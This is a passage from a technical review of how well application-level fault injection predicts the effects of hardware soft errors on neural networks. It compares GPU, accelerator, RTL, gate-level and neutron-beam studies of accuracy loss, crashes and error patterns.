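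The difference in crashes is harder to explain by the choice of denominator or number format. Configuration flips caused a crash or halt in 1.12 percent of runs, while the application-level campaigns caused none. *One Flip Away from Chaos*, by Gongye and Fei, helps explain this difference. They flipped single bits in a compiled 8-bit network and ran it on a DPU with an intact circuit. The compiled file contained instructions and settings as well as weights, and some flips made the program fail or locked up the whole system. A fault can therefore cause a crash without damaging the circuit, but it must be able to reach something other than the network's numbers.

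Gongye and Fei also describe 8-bit weights as more resistant to single bit flips than floating-point weights. If Buccellato and colleagues had flipped bits in the 8-bit weights that the DPU uses, they would probably have found fewer severe errors, and the rates per injected fault would have been closer together. They acknowledge that application-level injection might still be a valid approximation for data faults and plan to separate these from configuration faults in future work.

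### Equal numbers of faults on a GPU

Jia and colleagues compared more similar methods, both of which corrupted numbers without altering the circuit. They used PyTorchFI and MRFI to corrupt the outputs of convolutional layers, and their own tool, TensorDynamic, to corrupt the registers in which an A100's Tensor Cores store their results. They tested ResNet20, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and the object detector YOLOv9 on 20 photographs.

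Both methods injected the same number of faults, from 10 to 1,000. Each fault either multiplied a value by a factor between 10 and 1,000 or flipped bit 30, the top exponent bit. The instruction-level faults generally did less damage, and the gap grew with the number and size of the faults.

Jia and colleagues then tried to use instruction-level faults to match the damage from 500 application-level faults that each multiplied a layer output by 1,000. The application-level faults had reduced ResNet20's accuracy to 15.92 percent and MobileNetV2's to 58.29 percent. Coming close to this typically required 10,000 to 100,000 instruction-level faults, which is 20 to 200 times as many, and often a multiplication factor 10 to 100 times larger. For MobileNetV2, these increases were often still not enough.

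They attribute the gap partly to registers that contain zero, which made up 8.3 to 14.8 percent of the result registers on average, depending on the network. Multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, and flipping bit 30 changes it only to 2.0. They also found that about 15 percent of the faults injected into a standalone convolution were masked before they reached its output. Neither effect is large enough to explain the gap. If 15 percent of faults are masked, injecting about 1.2 times as many makes up for the loss. Even if the two effects did not overlap, the combined factor would be about 1.4, far below 20.

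The timing of the fault probably explains more. A Tensor Core computes each output as a running total, and TensorDynamic can corrupt that total before it is complete. Suppose an output of 2.0 is the sum of eight terms of 0.25. Multiplying the finished output by 1,000 gives 2,000. Multiplying the running total by 1,000 after the first term gives 250, and the remaining terms bring it to 251.75, so the error is one eighth as large. If some terms are positive and others negative, the running total can be larger than the final result, and the earlier fault can then cause the larger error. Timing can't explain the gap for flips of bit 30, which usually make a number so large that the remaining terms hardly matter.

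The distribution of faults over the images may matter even more. The three classifiers processed batches of 100 images. If an injector spreads 500 faults randomly over a batch, each image receives five on average, and fewer than one image is expected to receive none. TensorDynamic instead injects faults into the first threads that execute the chosen instruction, and these threads may well process neighbouring parts of the same few images. If 500 faults hit only five images, they can change at most five of the 100 answers. More faults would then increase the damage mainly by reaching more images.

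Jia and colleagues don't report how many images each method affected, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. It can't explain the whole gap, because they found a similar one for YOLOv9, which processed only two images at a time.

Jia and colleagues also matched layers only approximately. They divided each inference into intervals, then paired a GPU kernel with a convolutional layer at a similar relative position in the interval. Some kernels may therefore have been paired with the wrong layer, and layers can differ greatly in their sensitivity to faults. Mismatches would add noise to the comparison, but they wouldn't produce a gap in the same direction for all four networks unless they consistently favoured one method.

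Fixing the flip at bit 30 ensured that both methods injected a severe error. Flips at random positions would probably give a smaller absolute difference in accuracy between them. A real soft error is also usually a single event, and the methods differed least with few faults. The experiments are therefore better evidence about heavily corrupted inferences than about ordinary soft errors.

The result also covers only one type of instruction. Jia and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory and registers, and corrupted only the results of matrix multiplications. Chai and colleagues flipped register bits in many types of instruction and found that matrix multiplications were among the least vulnerable, and that corrupted addresses caused most of the crashes. An injector that also corrupted addresses could make the hardware look much more fragile than TensorDynamic does.

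### How application-level injection can understate the damage

Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, reached the opposite conclusion from Jia and colleagues. They studied accelerators built for neural networks and found that standard application-level injection greatly underestimates how much soft errors reduce accuracy. They attribute this to application-level tools injecting the wrong mixture of faults.

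Tyagi and colleagues define a network's resiliency accuracy (RA) as its expected accuracy, given that a soft error has occurred:

$$\text{RA} = \sum_j p_j A_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the network's accuracy with a fault in bit $j$ of some value, and $p_j$ is the probability that a soft error hits that bit. Tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI are normally used with every $p_j$ equal. In a real accelerator, a soft error can hit a value in a register only while the register holds it, so values in layers that take a long time to compute are exposed for longer.

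For example, imagine a network with two layers. The first has 1,000 weights and takes 90 percent of the running time, and the second has 9,000 weights and takes 10 percent. A fault costs ten points of accuracy in the first layer and one point in the second. An injector that picks weights at random puts only 10 percent of its faults in the first layer and estimates an average loss of

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9 \text{ points}$$

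If soft errors instead hit the layers in proportion to their running time, the average loss is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1 \text{ points}$$

The injector would understate the loss by a factor of almost five, even if it simulated each fault perfectly. Real differences in exposure can be larger than in this example. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that a weight in YOLOv3's first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

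Application-level tools also leave out the accelerator's control registers, which made up 17 percent of the flip-flops in the systolic array that Tyagi and colleagues simulated. These registers store values such as addresses and signals that mark data as valid, and a fault in them can crash the accelerator. Protecting them improved the estimated accuracy under faults more than protecting any other group.

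Other simplifications make application-level injection overestimate the damage from faults. A flipped weight in PyTorch corrupts every output that depends on it. In an accelerator, a register may hold the weight for only four multiplications before the chip loads another value, so a flip there corrupts only four outputs. Many registers may also be idle. In RTL simulations of ResNet-18, only 37 percent of the flip-flops were in use on average. The simulated RA was 88.4 percent. The formula gave 82.8 percent with every flip-flop treated as in use, and 87.0 percent after accounting for the idle ones.

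The total error in an application-level estimate therefore depends on the balance between these effects. For AlexNet, MobileNet and YOLOv3, Tyagi and colleagues found that the conventional method was too optimistic overall. Their reference values for these networks came from their own formula, because full RTL simulation would have taken too long. They checked the formula against RTL simulations of CifarNet and ResNet-18, but with only 20 images. The results are good evidence that the choice of faults matters, but the size of the underestimate is less certain.

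### Choosing between protections

A biased method could still be useful if it correctly identified the best protection. Esposito and colleagues tested this with three protections that keep abnormally large values from spreading through a network. Ranger restricts values to a valid range. Swap ReLU6 replaces the activation function with one that caps its output at 6. Adaptive Clipper also bounds the activation functions, and it fine-tunes the weights.

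The instruction-level faults in this study were permanent. Each was a bit stuck at 0 or 1 for one thread on an RTX 3060 Ti, either in a register or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit. Esposito and colleagues tested 10,496 faults in registers and 1,536 in arithmetic units on LeNet5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, with and without the protections.

They first compared these faults with single corrupted bits in weights. They report that no more than 10 percent of the application-level faults changed a prediction, compared with up to 31 percent of the instruction-level faults. Register faults also caused DUEs in up to 47.5 percent of runs, mainly through illegal memory accesses. Neither the application-level faults nor the faults in arithmetic units caused any DUEs. As on the DPU, a fault could cause a crash only if it could affect something other than the network's numerical values.

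A stuck register bit can corrupt many values, so comparing it with a single corrupted weight isn't entirely fair. Esposito and colleagues therefore measured how often each stuck bit changed a value and converted this into a bit error rate. They then flipped bits in weights or layer outputs at similar rates. The table shows accuracies for the higher range they tested, $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$.

| Network and fault location | Unprotected | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
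|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, weights | 66.56% | 72.45% | **81.63%** | 69.37% |
| MobileNetV2, layer outputs | 67.36% | 51.28% | 58.66% | **68.08%** |
| MobileNetV2, arithmetic units | 34.32% | 49.11% | 60.63% | **68.47%** |
| ResNet18, weights | 30.66% | 41.26% | 30.64% | **43.92%** |
| ResNet18, layer outputs | 73.99% | 75.96% | 70.97% | **80.37%** |
| ResNet18, arithmetic units | 67.27% | 50.35% | **71.70%** | 42.53% |

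For MobileNetV2, the most effective protection depended more on which values were corrupted than on whether faults were injected at the application or hardware level. Ranger gave the highest accuracy both with faults in layer outputs, injected in PyTorch, and with faults in the GPU's arithmetic units. Swap ReLU6 gave the highest accuracy only with faults in weights.

The results conflict more clearly for ResNet18. Both kinds of application-level injection favoured Ranger, but with faults in arithmetic units, Ranger was almost 25 points less accurate than the unprotected network. This happened only in the higher range of error rates. Below $10^{-6}$, Ranger was again the best option with these faults, at 81.95 percent.

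The ranking also depends on whether one compares accuracy under faults or the accuracy lost to faults. Swap ReLU6 reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 88.14 to 72.80 percent even without faults, but it lost the fewest additional percentage points under faults in all three ResNet18 rows. It lost 42.2 points with faults in weights, 1.8 with faults in layer outputs and 1.1 with faults in arithmetic units. Measured by accuracy lost to faults, Swap ReLU6 ranks first under both application-level and instruction-level injection, though the two methods still give different results for Ranger.

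The paper is inconsistent about MobileNetV2. In its results section, Adaptive Clipper is the best protection at the instruction level and Swap ReLU6 is the best at the application level, but the conclusion reverses the two. Two of the fault-free accuracies listed for MobileNetV2 are also identical to those for ResNet18, which suggests a copying error. The study shows that the ranking of protections can change between the two levels, but it is not a reliable guide to which protection to use.

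Crashes also affect the accuracy figures. The table includes no register faults because, according to Esposito and colleagues, those that corrupted this many values made the GPU hang or crash. They could therefore measure accuracy only for relatively mild register faults, and an engineer who looked only at accuracy would miss the most serious ones. With the mild faults, unprotected ResNet18 still reached 87.08 percent, about a point below its fault-free accuracy.

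A protection can appear more or less effective under different error models, even at the same level of injection. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) tested five protections with two application-level error models. With single bit flips in weights, ResNet18 with Swap ReLU6 lost at most 13 percent of its accuracy. With many flips in layer outputs, arranged to imitate a faulty GPU core, the loss exceeded 35 percent. The 2024 study changed both the level of injection and the pattern of corrupted values, so we can't tell from it which change altered the ranking.

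### Disagreement between hardware-level methods

Jia and colleagues and Esposito and colleagues both treat instruction-level injection as the more realistic method. Yang and colleagues tested whether its results agree with those of an even more detailed method. They used NVBitFI to measure the SVF of 11 programs on a real Tesla V100, and gpuFI-4 to measure their AVF on a simulated GPU of the same generation. The programs included image processing, graph search and physics simulations. One trains a small neural network, but none performs deep-learning inference.

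In 23 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 programs (42 percent), the program with the higher SVF had the lower AVF. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 27 or 28 pairs would be in opposite order by chance, so the SVF ranking helped very little in predicting the AVF ranking for these programs. The results for the programs' individual kernels were similar, with 109 of 253 pairs in opposite order.

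The main reason is probably that an SVF leaves out faults in unused hardware. Suppose program A has an SVF of 80 percent but uses only 5 percent of the registers, and program B has an SVF of 40 percent but uses half of them. Without other sources of masking, the registers' AVF would be about 4 percent for A and 20 percent for B. A strike on the registers is therefore more likely to make B fail, even though A is more sensitive to each corrupted value.

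A similar reversal occurred with LUD, a matrix program, and HotSpot, a heat simulation. LUD had the higher SVF, with silent errors in 74.47 percent of runs, but HotSpot had the higher AVF and used more of most hardware resources. But resource use wasn't always a reliable guide, and some other reversals were harder to explain.

The methods still disagreed on many pairs when Yang and colleagues compared them on more closely matched parts of the chip. The order was opposite for 23 of the 55 pairs when they compared the SVF with the AVF of the register file alone, and for 32 when they compared faults in loaded values with faults in the caches.

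Some of the reversals may be due to chance. With 3,000 injections per measurement, the margin of error was about 2.35 percentage points before the correction for unused hardware, and the final AVFs were only a few percent. Two programs with similar AVFs could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues count every pair without reporting how many of the differences exceed the margin of error.

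They also call the AVF the "ground truth", although they measured it on an unofficial simulator and injected faults only into the register file, shared memory and caches. The two GPUs were similar but not identical, and the tools supported different compute capabilities, so the programs' machine code probably differed too. These weaknesses make the exact number of reversals uncertain, but the SVF still has the basic problem that it ignores how much of the chip a program uses.

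The methods could even give different results on whether a protection helped. Yang and colleagues ran three copies of each computation and took a majority vote. Instruction-level injection then showed no silent errors, but faults injected in the simulator still caused some. For example, a fault can hit a cache line that holds part of the final output after the program has read it for the last time. The cache later writes the wrong value to memory, and no software check can catch it.

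Tripling the work also increased memory use, which gave faults more opportunities to cause crashes. In one kernel of the neural-network training program, the protection slightly reduced the SVF but greatly increased the AVF. An engineer who relied on the SVF would have kept a protection that made this kernel more likely to fail.

It isn't clear how often such reversals would occur between neural networks, whose computation is more uniform than that of these programs, but Tyagi and colleagues describe the error they found in application-level injection as the neural-network version of the same mismatch. *ENFOR-SA* injects faults into an RTL model of a systolic array, which allows a more direct comparison of software-visible and hardware vulnerability for neural networks.

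### Which contradictions are real

Buccellato and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Jia and colleagues, but both can be right. A broken circuit can do more damage than one wrong weight, and a wrong value inside a Tensor Core can do less damage than a wrong layer output. An engineer could observe both in the same network. The conclusions would conflict only as general claims about application-level injection, which neither experiment can support.

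The disagreement between Jia and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues is harder to dismiss, since both studied soft errors during computation. But Jia and colleagues excluded control hardware and injected equal numbers of faults into roughly matching layers, while Tyagi and colleagues included control hardware and weighted each fault by its probability. An application-level tool could overestimate the effect of a typical data fault and still underestimate the average damage, because it omits control faults and injects too few faults into the most exposed layers.

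Injectors that corrupted only weights and layer outputs caused no crashes, but faults in configuration bits and GPU registers caused some. Changing the denominator or number format would not remove this difference, because those injectors never produced a crash to count. The reversals that Yang and colleagues found also matter in practice, at least where the AVFs clearly differ. Counting faults in unused registers changes the denominator, but a program that leaves most registers unused is also less likely to fail when a particle hits the register file.

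The evidence is weakest on how much of the remaining difference comes from the injection level itself. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to use the same number format, fault duration, affected images and error criterion at both levels, and choose faults that correspond to the same physical events. None of the four comparisons met all of these conditions. Buccellato and colleagues used the same networks and images but different number formats. Jia and colleagues matched the number of faults but not their exact locations, and Esposito and colleagues matched the error rate but not the pattern of corrupted values. Yang and colleagues ran the same programs but drew their faults from different sets of bits.

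## Which hardware effects do application-level error models leave out?

An application-level error model leaves out everything that happens between a particle strike and the first wrong value that software could read. It therefore overstates the network's fragility when hardware effects would have removed the fault, and understates it when they would have spread the fault or stopped the program.

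### Faults that never reach the network

Many bits hold no live data, meaning data that the program will still read. The spiking network that Nijsink and colleagues tested in a neutron beam used only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits in its weight memory, or 3.9 percent. The beam flipped a bit in this memory about every 46 seconds, but flipped one that the network used only about every 20 minutes. An injector that picks from the network's weights always hits a live bit, so applying its error rate to the whole memory would overstate failures by a factor of about 26.

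A flip in a live register can also be harmless if it happens after the chip has read the value for the last time. Suppose a register receives a weight at cycle 100, the chip last reads it at cycle 140, and the next weight arrives at cycle 200. Only flips in the first 40 of those 100 cycles can affect a result. Weight injection in PyTorch leaves out this harmless period because the injector flips the weight before the run begins.

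Arithmetic can also cancel a fault, for example when a corrupted weight is multiplied by an input of 0. An injector that corrupts weights captures this effect because the framework still does the multiplication, but one that corrupts the layer's output misses it because it acts after the multiplication.

The usual error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each word of memory, which let the chip correct one flipped bit and detect two. If a flip changes a stored weight from 0.5 to $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, the memory still returns 0.5 at the next read. Two flips in the same word raise an error, which usually causes a crash rather than a wrong answer. An application-level experiment that flips one bit of a stored weight therefore simulates a fault that a chip with ECC would have corrected.

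*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) assumes that ECC or parity protects the memory, caches and register file, so that faults arise only in arithmetic units and pipeline registers. It also assumes that these faults often appear in software as single bit flips, so it mainly injects those. The second assumption is much less safe, because a fault in the logic can change many bits and many values.

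### Faults that spread

When a chip uses one register for many outputs, a bit flip in that register corrupts only the outputs computed after the flip. Suppose a multiplier in a systolic array keeps one weight for 100 inputs, and a bit of the weight flips after the 60th. The last 40 products are wrong. Flipping the same bit of the weight in PyTorch would affect all 100, and flipping a bit in the layer's output would affect only one result.

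Faults in control logic can change which operations run, not just the numbers in them. If a bit flip makes a GPU's warp scheduler skip one multiply-and-add, all 32 threads in the warp miss a term in their running totals. To imitate this, an application-level injector would have to change 32 particular outputs by 32 different amounts. If the flip stops the warp, no change to a layer's output can imitate it.

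The values a fault corrupts also tend to form regular patterns. GPUs divide a large matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to one streaming multiprocessor (SM), so a scheduling fault can corrupt a whole rectangle of the output. The pattern affects how the error propagates through the next layer. Suppose 64 positive values in a feature map become zero, and the next layer keeps the largest value in each two-by-two square. If the zeros are scattered, most of them disappear because their squares still contain a correct positive value, whereas an aligned eight-by-eight block of zeros leaves a four-by-four block of zeros.

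### Soft errors in a systolic array

RTL simulation can show which registers propagate soft errors. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* reports such a study from KU Leuven. The simulated accelerator multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds the products in 32-bit registers. It then scales and rounds each sum and clips it to 8 bits. In each faulty run, the researchers flipped one bit in a random pipeline register at a random cycle.

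The most sensitive register was the accumulator, which adds up the partial sums for each column of the array. For each network, the table gives the approximate worst-case probability that a bit flip there changed the predicted class.

| Network | Dataset | Fault-free accuracy | Flips that changed the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.9% | 25% |
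| LeNet | MNIST | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 70.8% | 30% |

Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the class. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger range of the 32-bit registers and to the accumulator holding its value for longer. Range matters even though the chip clips the result. For example, suppose the accumulator holds 10,240 and the chip divides by 256, giving 40. Flipping any of the lowest eight bits changes the result by at most 1. But flipping any of bits 15 to 30, which are half of the 32, makes the result too large for 8 bits, so the chip clips it to the maximum of 127. If the bit flips after the chip has reduced the result to 8 bits, only one of the eight possible flips raises the value by more than 16.

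An injector that flips random bits in 8-bit layer outputs would therefore understate the effect of faults in this register. One that flips bits in 32-bit floats could produce values around $10^{38}$, which this accelerator can't represent.

Some long-lived registers posed little danger. In LeNet on MNIST, almost 18 percent of flips in the pooling register of a two-by-two array changed the network's scores, but hardly any changed the predicted class. The register has only 8 bits, and LeNet uses pooling only in its early layers.

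The researchers attribute LeNet's higher rate on CIFAR-10 to its lower accuracy, since a small error can change an uncertain network's answer. This is plausible, but the images and the network's input layer changed too. They also found that the 32-bit registers inside the array became less sensitive as the array grew, but a larger array has more of these registers, so it won't necessarily fail less often. All three networks are tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

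### NVIDIA's gate-level campaign

A gate-level model is more detailed than RTL because it represents individual logic gates. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used one to study an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, reduced to two SMs. They modelled permanent faults, not soft errors, by forcing one signal in the logic to 0 or 1 throughout each simulation. ECC protected the caches and memory.

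The campaign took more than three million simulator hours. Its 63 small programs covered addition, multiplication, combined multiply-and-add and matrix multiplication, in several number formats. About 25,000 simulations ended in an SDC and about 28,000 in a DUE or a hang. Any difference in the output memory counted as an SDC. The SDCs contained about 600 million corrupted values.

| Corrupted value | Share |
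|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |
| Any other wrong value | 48.31% |

The zeros came mainly from faults in control logic. Such a fault can stop a computation or send its result to the wrong place, so the correct location keeps its initial value, which was zero in these tests. In a real network, the location might still hold numbers from an earlier layer, and an injector that writes zeros would then not reproduce the fault's effect.

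The percentages are shares of corrupted values, not of faults. The average SDC case had about 24,000 corrupted values, and faults in the control units often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of an SM's output. One such fault can add as many values to the table as thousands of faults that each corrupt a few values. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so account for many of the faults.

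Single-bit flips made up less than 40 percent of the other wrong values. This is unsurprising for arithmetic faults, since one error can carry into higher bits. For example, adding an error of 1 to 7 (0111) gives 8 (1000), which differs in all four bits. The flips were also more common in the low bits than in the exponent. A standard injector that picks one of a float's 32 bits at random hits the exponent a quarter of the time, so it probably produces too many enormous numbers and too few moderate errors.

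The addresses of the corrupted values were periodic. Faults in the Tensor Cores, for instance, produced patterns that repeated every 16 values in floating-point outputs (e.g. values 5, 21 and 37). Faults elsewhere produced periods of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Tung and colleagues suggest that this happens because the GPU processes data in groups that share hardware.

Some of these findings should carry over to soft errors. Tung and colleagues distinguish soft errors from stuck signals, and say that transient faults can be modelled as memory bit flips. But a soft error can also begin as a pulse in the logic, which ECC on a GPU does not correct. The pulse travels through the same gates as the effect of a stuck signal, so it can also change several bits of one result.

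The number of corrupted values is less likely to carry over to soft errors. A stuck signal corrupts every sixteenth value in a large matrix, but a soft error at the same point might corrupt only one value, or those of a single warp. A flip in a control register that keeps its value for the whole kernel would be an exception. The 50.68 percent figure is probably the least transferable, because it depends on how much of the output each control fault erased.

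### Neutron-beam tests

Beam tests come closest to natural conditions because the neutrons can strike every part of the chip, including parts that no injector can reach. ChipIR, a facility in England, produces neutrons with energies similar to those of atmospheric neutrons, at roughly a billion times the natural rate. The experimenter runs a program in the beam again and again and counts the wrong outputs. The failure rate at sea level is then

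$$\text{FIT} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{fluence}} \times 13 \times 10^9$$

Nijsink and colleagues recorded 492 weight-memory flips during a test in which $1.18 \times 10^{11}$ neutrons crossed each square centimetre (the fluence). In New York, 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, which gives about 54 FIT, or one flip in roughly 2,100 years on the ground.

The main weakness of a beam test is that the experimenter doesn't know which bit the neutron struck. If an object detector misses a pedestrian, the fault could have started in a cache, a scheduler or a multiplier. Engineers can use the test to measure how often the detector fails, but not to work out which part to protect or which software error would imitate the fault.

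### Can fault injection predict beam results?

To find out, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, tested 15 programs on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Two of the programs were the object detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The team used the beam twice, first to measure the parts of the GPU and then to check the prediction for each complete program:

1. Run small programs in the beam that repeat one type of instruction, to measure how often neutrons corrupt it.
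2. Inject single bit flips into the complete program with SASSIFI or NVBitFI, to measure how often a corrupted instruction spoils the output.
3. Multiply the two results for each instruction type, weight them by how often the program uses that type and how busy it keeps the GPU, and add them up. If ECC is off, add a similar term for memory.
4. Run the complete program in the beam and compare the measured failure rate with the prediction.

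For SDCs, most predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate, and 25 of the 38 were too low. The error varied widely between the two detectors. On the older GPU without ECC, the beam caused SDCs in YOLOv2 at 12 times the predicted rate, but the prediction for YOLOv3 was 7 times too high. The paper's averages look better than the individual results because overestimates count as negative numbers and partly cancel the underestimates.

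Predictions for DUEs were far less accurate. On the older GPU, measured rates were on average 120 times the predicted rates with ECC off and 629 times with it on. On the newer GPU, the factors were 60 with ECC off and 46,700 with it on. The injectors corrupted instructions and registers, but many crashes probably began in schedulers, in the synchronization between the GPU and its host computer, or in other hardware the injectors couldn't reach. ECC also causes some DUEs when it detects an error it can't correct.

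An injector that changes only weights and layer outputs would have even less chance of predicting the DUE rate.

### A fault model based on neutron results

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) irradiated GPUs running the detectors YOLOv1, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet. Because a failure rate doesn't show how serious the failures are, they separated critical silent data corruptions (SDCs), which changed a classification or detection, from tolerable ones, which changed only the output values. Detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) were more common than SDCs in every configuration.

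Most of the errors that ECC removed were harmless. The critical share of SDCs rose from 8 percent without ECC to 61 percent with it in YOLOv1, and from 5 to 25 percent in Faster R-CNN. The paper concludes that ECC does little to reduce the number of critical errors, but the 21 percent fall it reports in YOLOv1's SDC rate doesn't fit that conclusion. For every 100 SDCs without ECC, there would be 79 with it, and the number of critical ones would rise from 8 to about 48. If the rate instead fell *to* 21 percent of its earlier value, the number would rise only from 8 to about 13, which is closer to the paper's conclusion.

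To see what the remaining errors looked like, the team irradiated GPUs that were running matrix multiplication alone, which accounts for 70 to 86 percent of the operations in these networks. They sorted the wrong outputs by shape:

- **Single**: one wrong element.
- **Line**: several wrong elements in one row or column.
- **Square**: four or more wrong elements that form a rectangle.
- **Random**: wrong elements with no clear pattern.

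In most cases, one neutron corrupted more than one element. ECC corrected the memory faults that cause single and line errors, so square errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The team attributes square errors to faults in scheduling or in the execution of several threads, and considers them potentially the most harmful to a network.

They then modified NVBitFI to try to reproduce the beam results. The modified tool injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3: a single bit flip, a random value in one register, random values in all 32 threads of a warp, and zeros in all 32 threads. The warp-wide faults were based on an earlier RTL study, in which one fault in shared hardware could corrupt a whole warp.

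| Faults in YOLOv3 | Critical SDCs, 16-bit floats | Critical SDCs, 32-bit floats |
|---|---|---|
| One random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four kinds combined | About 24% | About 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The combined figures were 3.53 and 8.66 times those for single bit flips alone. The difference also matters for application-level injection, because a single bit flip in the matrix multiplication tests always corrupted exactly one output element, just as flipping one value in a layer's output does.

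The close match with the beam is less convincing than the finding that single flips are too mild. The team injected 2,000 faults of each kind, but nobody had measured how often each kind occurs in a real GPU, and a different mixture could have given a much higher or lower result. They also injected faults only on images that had produced critical errors in the beam, which may have raised the figures. The beam percentages are shares of SDCs, while the injection percentages may be shares of all injected faults.

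*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* similarly combines beam tests and software injection to evaluate 12 vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models.

### A 2025 beam test on an accelerator

GPU results may not apply to simpler chips, because GPUs have a lot of control hardware. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision transformers on Google's Coral, a small accelerator that consists mainly of a systolic array and unprotected input buffers. A separate computer outside the beam ran the drivers and checked the results. SDCs were far more common than DUEs, the opposite of the GPU result. Few SDCs changed the predicted class.

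The team couldn't read the results of individual layers during an inference, so they ran single blocks of the network in the beam, recorded the corrupted outputs and inserted them into the full model. Errors in the patch embedding, which first turns pieces of the image into vectors, changed the predicted class in about 15 percent of cases in one model and 20 percent in another. Errors in the later transformer layers were more frequent but rarely changed the class. Because this method uses errors caused by neutrons, it doesn't require guessing which bits to flip. It assumes that a block fails in the same way alone as it does within the full model.

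The paper equates its 266 hours of beam time with more than 258 billion years of natural exposure, and ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* repeats the figure. The unit should probably be hours, because the paper also equates one minute in the beam with 1,844 years, which makes 266 hours equal to about 29 million years, or 258 billion hours.

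### Where a flipped weight is a fair model

None of this rules out application-level injection for faults in stored data without error-correcting codes (ECC). *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) defends it on the grounds that weights usually stay in main memory for the whole run and some systems omit ECC because of its cost. A particle that flips a bit in unprotected memory has the same effect as an injector that flips that bit in a tensor. The paper also considers flips in layer outputs a good approximation in general, but the GPU results make that harder to accept.

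Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, tested the argument for weights. They stored the weights and biases of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, in a memory chip without ECC and aimed the neutron beam at that chip. They also wrote a program that flipped random bits in the same weights at the rate they had measured for the memory. With 32-bit floats, accuracy changed in 1 of 17 complete runs in the beam and in 1 of 50 runs with simulated flips. In the 8-bit version, it did not change in either test.

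One faulty run on each side is weak evidence of agreement, but the simulated result is about what we would expect from the number format, because each simulated run had one random bit flip and, on average, one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit.

Occasionally a neutron in the beam also disturbed the memory's internal circuits and corrupted a block of up to 2,048 addresses, which single flips can't represent. These block errors were rare, at 0.58 FIT for the whole chip compared with about 25 FIT for isolated flips, but they occurred in four of the six complete runs in which the accuracy changed. ECC couldn't have repaired them, because they corrupted more than one bit per word. Software could imitate these faults once Matana Luza and colleagues knew which bits to change. When they copied recorded block errors into the network's weights, they reproduced failures seen in the beam, including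 one in which every later output was zero.

A model based on stored data fits less well when the beam also hits the circuits that do the computing. Nijsink and colleagues may have seen an example of this when accuracy dropped suddenly in their beam tests. They had protected the communication and configuration logic by triplicating it, so the cause may lie in the processor core. But the network was also learning during those runs, and learning from corrupted values could have damaged its weights.

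## Can hardware measurements make application-level injection accurate?

Hardware measurements can make application-level injection much more accurate for faults that corrupt a network's numbers, but they do little for faults that crash the chip. Engineers can find out in advance how hardware faults change an operator's output, then inject the same error patterns into it in software. This is convenient once the patterns exist, but a pattern from one chip or software library can be badly wrong for another. Engineers can also run the network in software and simulate the hardware in detail only for the operation that the fault strikes. This method works out the error pattern afresh for every fault, but only for the part of the chip that it simulates.

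### The pattern that software has to reproduce

In an output-stationary 8×8 systolic array, each multiply-accumulate unit keeps the running total for one output value in place, while weights move from left to right along the rows and inputs move down the columns. Each column multiplies a given weight by a different input. If a weight of 20 enters a row and a particle flips the bit worth 64 after the second column has used the weight, the remaining six columns receive 84.

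| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Error in the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 | 320 | 0 | 64 | 192 |

One flipped bit makes four outputs in the row wrong, each by a different amount. If $e$ is the change in the weight, $c$ the first column that receives it and $x_k$ the input in column $k$, the error in output $k$ is

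$$\Delta y_k = e \times x_k \quad \text{for } k \geq c$$

and zero in the columns before $c$.

As with the multiplier in the previous section, flipping an output in PyTorch would corrupt too few values, and flipping the weight would corrupt too many. The array computes outputs in blocks called tiles, and the wrong weight would reach all eight columns of the tile and every other tile that uses it. In a convolution with 56×56 feature maps, that could be 3,136 outputs. To match the hardware, the injector has to pick a starting column and apply the wrong weight only from there to the edge of the tile.

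### Deriving patterns from an accelerator's design

For chips built only to run neural networks, engineers can often work out such patterns by analyzing the design. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (Yi He, 2023) describes a framework called FIdelity that does this from block diagrams and the order in which the chip computes its outputs, without an RTL description. Most flip-flops on the data path hold a number that also exists in the software, such as a weight or a partial sum, so a bit flip in one of them corresponds to a change in that number in software. The chip also follows a fixed schedule, which determines which outputs use the number in a given cycle.

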